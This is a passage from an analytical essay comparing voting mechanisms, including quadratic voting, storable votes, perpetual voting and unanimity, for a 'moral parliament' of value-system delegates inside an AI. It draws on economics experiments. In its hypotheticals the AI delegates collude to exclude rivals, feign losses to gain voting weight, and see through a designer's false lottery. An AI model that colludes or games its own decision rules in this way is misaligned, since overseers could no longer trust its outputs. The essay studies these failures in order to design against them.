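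Casella and Macé explain that this result depends on symmetry, meaning that each voter sees other people's trades as equally likely to help or hurt. A voter who stays out of the market therefore expects to do as well as under a ban on trading, and the others trade only if they gain. A value system that everyone knows to be in the minority can't assume that it would do as well by staying out as it would under a ban.

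Xefteris and Ziros (2017), in *Vote Trading under Complete Information*, study vote trading when everyone knows what the others want and how strongly. An equilibrium in which nobody trades always exists. In another equilibrium, the keenest supporters of each side, one per side, buy everyone else's votes between them. In a large group, each side's power then depends almost entirely on how much those two buyers care.

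Suppose that in a parliament of 101 delegates, the keenest delegate on one side values full control at 30 and the keenest on the other values it at 10. By the model's formulas, the first side gets about 75 per cent of the power, and its buyer pays about 5.5 in total. The result is the same whether that side started with 11 votes or 90, and total welfare may rise or fall. Power sharing therefore doesn't stop a bloc from buying out most of its rivals, though it leaves the opposing buyer with some influence.

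*Vote trading in power-sharing systems* (Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros, 2018) reports a laboratory test in which trading raised total welfare under power sharing in every version tried, but not under majority rule. But even under power sharing, a substantial share of participants consistently lost from trading, which the theory had not predicted. A parliament of value systems could likewise do better on average while the same few members kept losing.

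Delegates might also refuse to adopt such a rule. In an experiment from *When do conflicting parties share political power*, a group that expected to be the majority could choose between majority rule and a system that gave each group influence in proportion to its size. Only a small fraction voted for the proportional system, which favoured the minority. A designer who wanted proportional rules would have to impose them and stop the parliament from repealing them.

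### Whether the lottery can stay imaginary

Newberry and Ord want delegates to bargain as if a lottery will decide, although the option with the most votes always wins. This works only if the delegates are almost certain that the lottery is real. In the earlier bargain between value systems P and Q, P's delegates gave up option A, worth 10 to them, for a compromise worth 6. They would have rejected that deal if they had been less than 98 per cent sure that the lottery was real, because P would then have done better by using its majority to take A.

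Capable delegates would eventually notice that the larger side always wins. A delegate built on a language model might have read about the scheme in its training data, since Newberry and Ord's report is public. A designer could erase the delegates' memories after every session, but they could not then return favours or keep promises, and the parliament would lose most of the gains from trading over time.

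Newberry and Ord suggest in a footnote that stipulated ignorance could also solve other problems of voting, such as the incentive to misrepresent one's preferences. In software, the designer would then have to maintain another false belief in the delegates. A designer probably can't rely on capable delegates to keep believing in a lottery that never takes place, and once they stop believing in it, they are in effect voting under majority rule.

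A designer could avoid the deception by holding real lotteries, limited to reversible decisions and to options with at least, say, 10 per cent of the votes. A value system with 8 per cent would then need allies to have any influence, and minorities would have no protection in irreversible decisions, where they may need it most.

### Votes saved for the issues that matter most

A delegate can also, without a trading partner, give up influence on one issue to gain it on another. Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, give each voter a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues. A delegate can save its votes for what it cares about most, as with the voting budgets in Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley experiments.

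Letting delegates concentrate their votes on chosen issues can help even a minority that loses every ordinary vote. Suppose 60 delegates always oppose the other 40, and each delegate has ten votes to spread over ten issues. The 40 can put all 400 of their votes on one issue chosen at random. The majority has 600 votes, so it can match those 400 on only one of the ten issues, and the minority wins its chosen issue at least nine times in ten. Vote trading could not help this minority, because it has no pivotal vote to offer.

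Random choice doesn't help a value system with one absolute prohibition. If the majority knows which issue the prohibition concerns, it can put 401 votes there and ignore the minority on every other issue. The prohibition then fails, just as it would have under majority rule.

Storable votes can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of the three proposals is worth 3 to its sponsor and −2 to each other delegate, and each delegate has three votes. If all the delegates cast all their votes for their own proposals, all three proposals pass and each delegate loses 1. No delegate can do better by acting alone, since it would need all three of its votes to tie the vote on another proposal, which would leave its own with no support.

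The complexity of the system may matter less. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants cast more votes when they cared more. Participants didn't follow the theory's optimal strategies, but the overall results were still very close to the theoretical prediction.

### Making each extra vote cost more

Quadratic voting discourages delegates from using all their votes on one issue. *Voting Squared* (2015) presents it as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority. In the version without money, each voter has a budget of "voices", and the number of voices needed for an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it. One vote takes 1 voice, two take 4 and five take 25.

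Suppose a delegate has 25 voices and cares about issue X with strength 3 and issue Y with strength 4. It can use 9 voices to cast three votes on X and 16 to cast four on Y. If every vote has the same effect on the chance of winning, these votes are worth 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 to the delegate, while using all 25 voices to cast five votes on Y would be worth only 20. Casella and Macé show that under this assumption a voter does best by casting votes in proportion to the strength of its preferences.

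The delegate would cast the same votes if its theory used numbers a thousand times as large, so quadratic voting needs no common scale. It also handles the three proposals correctly. When each is worth 5 to its sponsor and −2 to the others, it gets five votes in favour and four against, and passes. When each is worth only 3, the opponents together outvote the sponsor. Without any deals between delegates, the rules compare as follows:

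| Result for each delegate | Proposals worth 5 to their sponsors | Proposals worth 3 to their sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Storable votes, all spent on own proposal | 1 | −1 |
| Quadratic voting, in proportion to preferences | 1 | 0 |

Deals can undo this advantage. Casella and Macé give an example with two voters who want the same results on two issues but care most about different ones. Each would spend 4 voices to cast two votes on the issue it cares about most. If each instead casts one vote on both issues, each issue still gets two votes, but each voter spends only 2 voices and can use the other 2 elsewhere. Casella and Macé know of no precise analysis of such collusion.

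Collusion can also shut out a rival. Suppose each of the three delegates has 33 voices, enough to cast five votes on one proposal and two on each of the others. Delegates 1 and 2 can each use 27 voices to cast three votes for proposal 1, three for proposal 2 and three against proposal 3. Together they have six votes on every proposal. Delegate 3 would need 36 voices to cast six votes on even one proposal, so it loses on all three however it votes.

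A longer agenda would protect the minority, because the pact would have to spread its votes more thinly. But a small minority would need a very long agenda. A united majority of 90 delegates could win every issue against a united minority of 10 on an agenda of up to 80 issues, compared with up to eight under storable votes.

A value system could also get more voting power from its budget by splitting it among several coordinated delegates. The designer could prevent this by giving each value system a single budget and weighting its votes by credence, as Ecoffet and Lehman did, but different value systems could still collude.

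### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested both methods on real political issues. They asked 647 Californians about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants divided 100 points among the four to show how much they cared about each.

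About half of the participants then received one bonus vote to add to their ordinary votes, a simple form of storable votes. The others used a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2 each, two with a weight of 1.5 each, or one with a weight of 2.

Neither method changed the result on any of the four propositions. To see how often they might, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group and tried four assumptions about how people use their votes. They scored each method on a scale from 0, for deciding at random, to 100 per cent, for always choosing the side with more points.

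| Average across the four assumptions | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Score under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Score under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Share of those simulations in which total value fell | 11% | 31% |

The minority won fairly often, usually when it cared more than the majority. But the differences in average score were not statistically significant, and quadratic voting had little room to improve on majority rule in its group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups, majority rule scored 89 per cent, storable votes 94 per cent and quadratic voting 97 per cent.

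Participants also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although it was optimal in theory for only 24 per cent. In simulations using people's actual choices, minority victories reduced total value in 28 per cent of cases under storable votes and 36 per cent under quadratic voting. Software delegates could probably calculate better, but they could also collude more easily than several hundred strangers filling in an online survey.

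### Rationing strong claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes a way to stop people from exaggerating how much they care. Each person reports their preferences on many similar problems, and must report each preference as often as the designer expects that person to hold it. For example, if a delegate's theory treats one decision in ten as vital, the delegate must call exactly ten decisions in a hundred vital. Calling a trivial decision vital would then leave the delegate one fewer claim for the decisions its theory does treat as vital.

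Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the losses from people hiding their preferences become negligible as the number of linked problems grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper but confirms the theorem, including the finding that the fraction of lies approaches zero.

An AI that makes thousands of decisions is a poorer fit for this method than that number suggests, because the theorem assumes that preferences on different problems are independent. A moral theory that counts against one medical decision will often count against the next hundred for the same reason. Casella and Macé consider the result intellectually beautiful but not meant for practical use.

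The designer would also have to find out how often a decision is vital under each theory, and delegates would have a reason to exaggerate. Rationing also doesn't distinguish between a theory that has few vital decisions because it is undemanding and one that has few because the AI already does what it recommends. If the AI's work changed, the second theory's delegates could suddenly have many more serious objections than their ration allowed.

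### Giving past losers more weight

The rules so far protect a minority by letting it choose where to use its influence. Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, protects it by tracking who has lost. Lackner and Maly (2021) explain in *Perpetual Voting* that such rules use past decisions to identify dissatisfied voters and aim for fairness over the whole sequence of decisions. These rules need no information about future decisions, which suits an AI that can't predict what it will face.

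*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes one family of these rules, in which each voter's weight depends on how often that voter has been dissatisfied. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. Suppose value system P has 65 delegates and Q has 35, the two disagree on every decision, and each delegate's weight is 1 plus the number of times it has lost.

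| Decision | P's total weight | Q's total weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 | P |
| 2 | 65 | 70 | Q |
| 3 | 130 | 70 | P |
| 4 | 130 | 105 | P |
| 5 | 130 | 140 | Q |

Q wins three of the first ten decisions, close to its share of the seats, without trading or a lottery. No majority can keep Q out forever under this rule, because each defeat increases Q's weight. Lackner originally studied guarantees for individual voters, such as a limit on how long anyone can go without a win. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines guarantees for groups of voters who agree, which are stronger for larger groups. Group guarantees seem better suited to a parliament in which all delegates of a value system want the same thing.

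But every loss counts equally in the record. Q might win a decision about the format of a report and then lose one about an irreversible action. A planning component that favoured P could exploit this by offering Q a trivial victory just before an important vote.

Delegates could also pretend to lose. Suppose everyone prefers the same option in the first decision, but Q's delegates vote for a hopeless alternative. The popular option still wins, but the software records a loss for Q, which then wins the next decision by 70 to 65. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) finds that almost every rule that aims for fairness across issues is open to this kind of manipulation. Under rules that settle issues one after another, however, a free-rider can end up less satisfied with later decisions.

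### Requiring more than a majority

Under unanimity, a trade cannot pass a proposal that leaves a delegate worse off unless that delegate consents. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, Charroin and Vanberg (2024) simulated how much this matters, using committees of three or five members who voted on up to 18 projects with random values. Members took turns proposing the deal that benefited them most, ignoring its effects on members outside it. The payoffs below are averages, scaled so that unanimity without deals equals 1 for each committee size.

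| | Majority, no deals | Majority, deals | Unanimity, no deals | Unanimity, deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, 3 projects | 2 | 1.84 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Three members, 18 projects | 2 | 1.52 | 1 | 1.87 |
| Five members, 9 projects | 6 | 3.75 | 1 | 3.73 |
| Five members, 18 projects | 6 | 2.98 | 1 | 4.84 |

When deals are possible and there are enough projects, unanimity does better than majority rule. With five members and 18 projects, deals halved the payoff under majority rule and raised it almost fivefold under unanimity.

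People found those deals hard to make. Charroin and Vanberg also ran an experiment in which 144 participants voted in groups of three and could chat but not sign binding agreements. Under unanimity, groups failed to pass any project about 24 per cent of the time. Predicted deals between two members succeeded in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for deals that needed all three. Some participants promised a vote and changed it at the last moment, and many complaints about betrayal appeared in the chat. Software that enforced contracts would prevent such broken promises.

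Under a unanimity rule, a theory with 1 per cent of the credence could still use its veto to demand large concessions, so allocating seats in proportion to credence would mean very little. Unanimity also favours whatever happens by default, which for an AI could mean allowing a harm to continue. *Voting Squared* similarly argues that supermajority rules can cause gridlock.

A two-thirds rule would weaken the veto, but also the protection. A bloc with 65 of 100 seats would need only two more votes, which could come from any of the other 35 delegates. If several small value systems competed to offer those votes, the ones chosen could end up accepting very little in return, and the rest would get nothing.

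A designer might therefore require unanimity only for a few questions, such as whether a value system keeps its seats in the AI's successor. Outdated views would then be hard to remove, unless seats still depended on the AI's credences, which a bloc might influence.

### Pacts that expire

Entrenchment is harder if every contract ends with the session, because delegate 3 can then make a better offer before the next session and restart the cycle of changing deals.

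The same limit would prevent many good agreements, such as the one in Lloyd's example, where a theory gives up its share of a resource now in return for control of the whole resource later.

Patient delegates might not need contracts, because the hope of later support can hold a pact together, as in Carrubba and Volden's model. Charroin and Vanberg cite a more optimistic model by Macé and Treibich (2024), in which committee members who expect future benefits support every project that helps the group overall, unless their preferences are too strongly opposed. An expiry date would leave both kinds of informal cooperation in place, including narrow pacts that shut others out.

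A narrower rule could allow long contracts but refuse to enforce any term that forbids deals with other delegates. Under the lottery, such a term keeps delegate 3 at −1. Without it, either member of the pact can gain by trading with delegate 3. But under majority rule, an agreement to pass all three proposals needs a term that stops two delegates from leaving to form their own pact. The software would therefore have to distinguish terms that exclude a delegate from terms that prevent exclusion.

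### Banning trades

In Charroin and Vanberg's simulations with five members and 18 projects, majority rule produced twice as much value without deals as with them, and more than unanimity did with or without deals. Under unanimity, banning deals would destroy almost four fifths of the value.

These figures favour a ban under majority rule because the simulations drew each member's values independently, so nobody belonged to a lasting minority. If the same 40 delegates lost every vote, a ban would leave them with nothing. It would also block the trades that let three delegates pass proposals worth 5 to each sponsor, and stop delegates from agreeing to a compromise that both sides prefer to a fight.

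Some harmful deals might not happen even without a ban. In Charroin and Vanberg's experiment, participants under majority rule made about 45 per cent of the predicted deals that would benefit the group overall, but only 22 per cent of those that would harm it. They seem to have held back partly out of concern for the others. Developers could try to train delegates to show the same restraint.

A ban on vote trading would do less harm if delegates could still move their own votes from one issue to another. Casella and Macé review vote markets, vote trades and rules that allow this, and judge storable votes and quadratic voting with voices the most encouraging, because voters in effect trade only with themselves. A ban would be hard to enforce, because although the software can refuse to transfer votes or record contracts, it can't easily tell whether a delegate that votes for a rival's proposal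 has changed its mind or is returning a favour. Secret ballots would at least make favours harder to repay, as they did in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiments.
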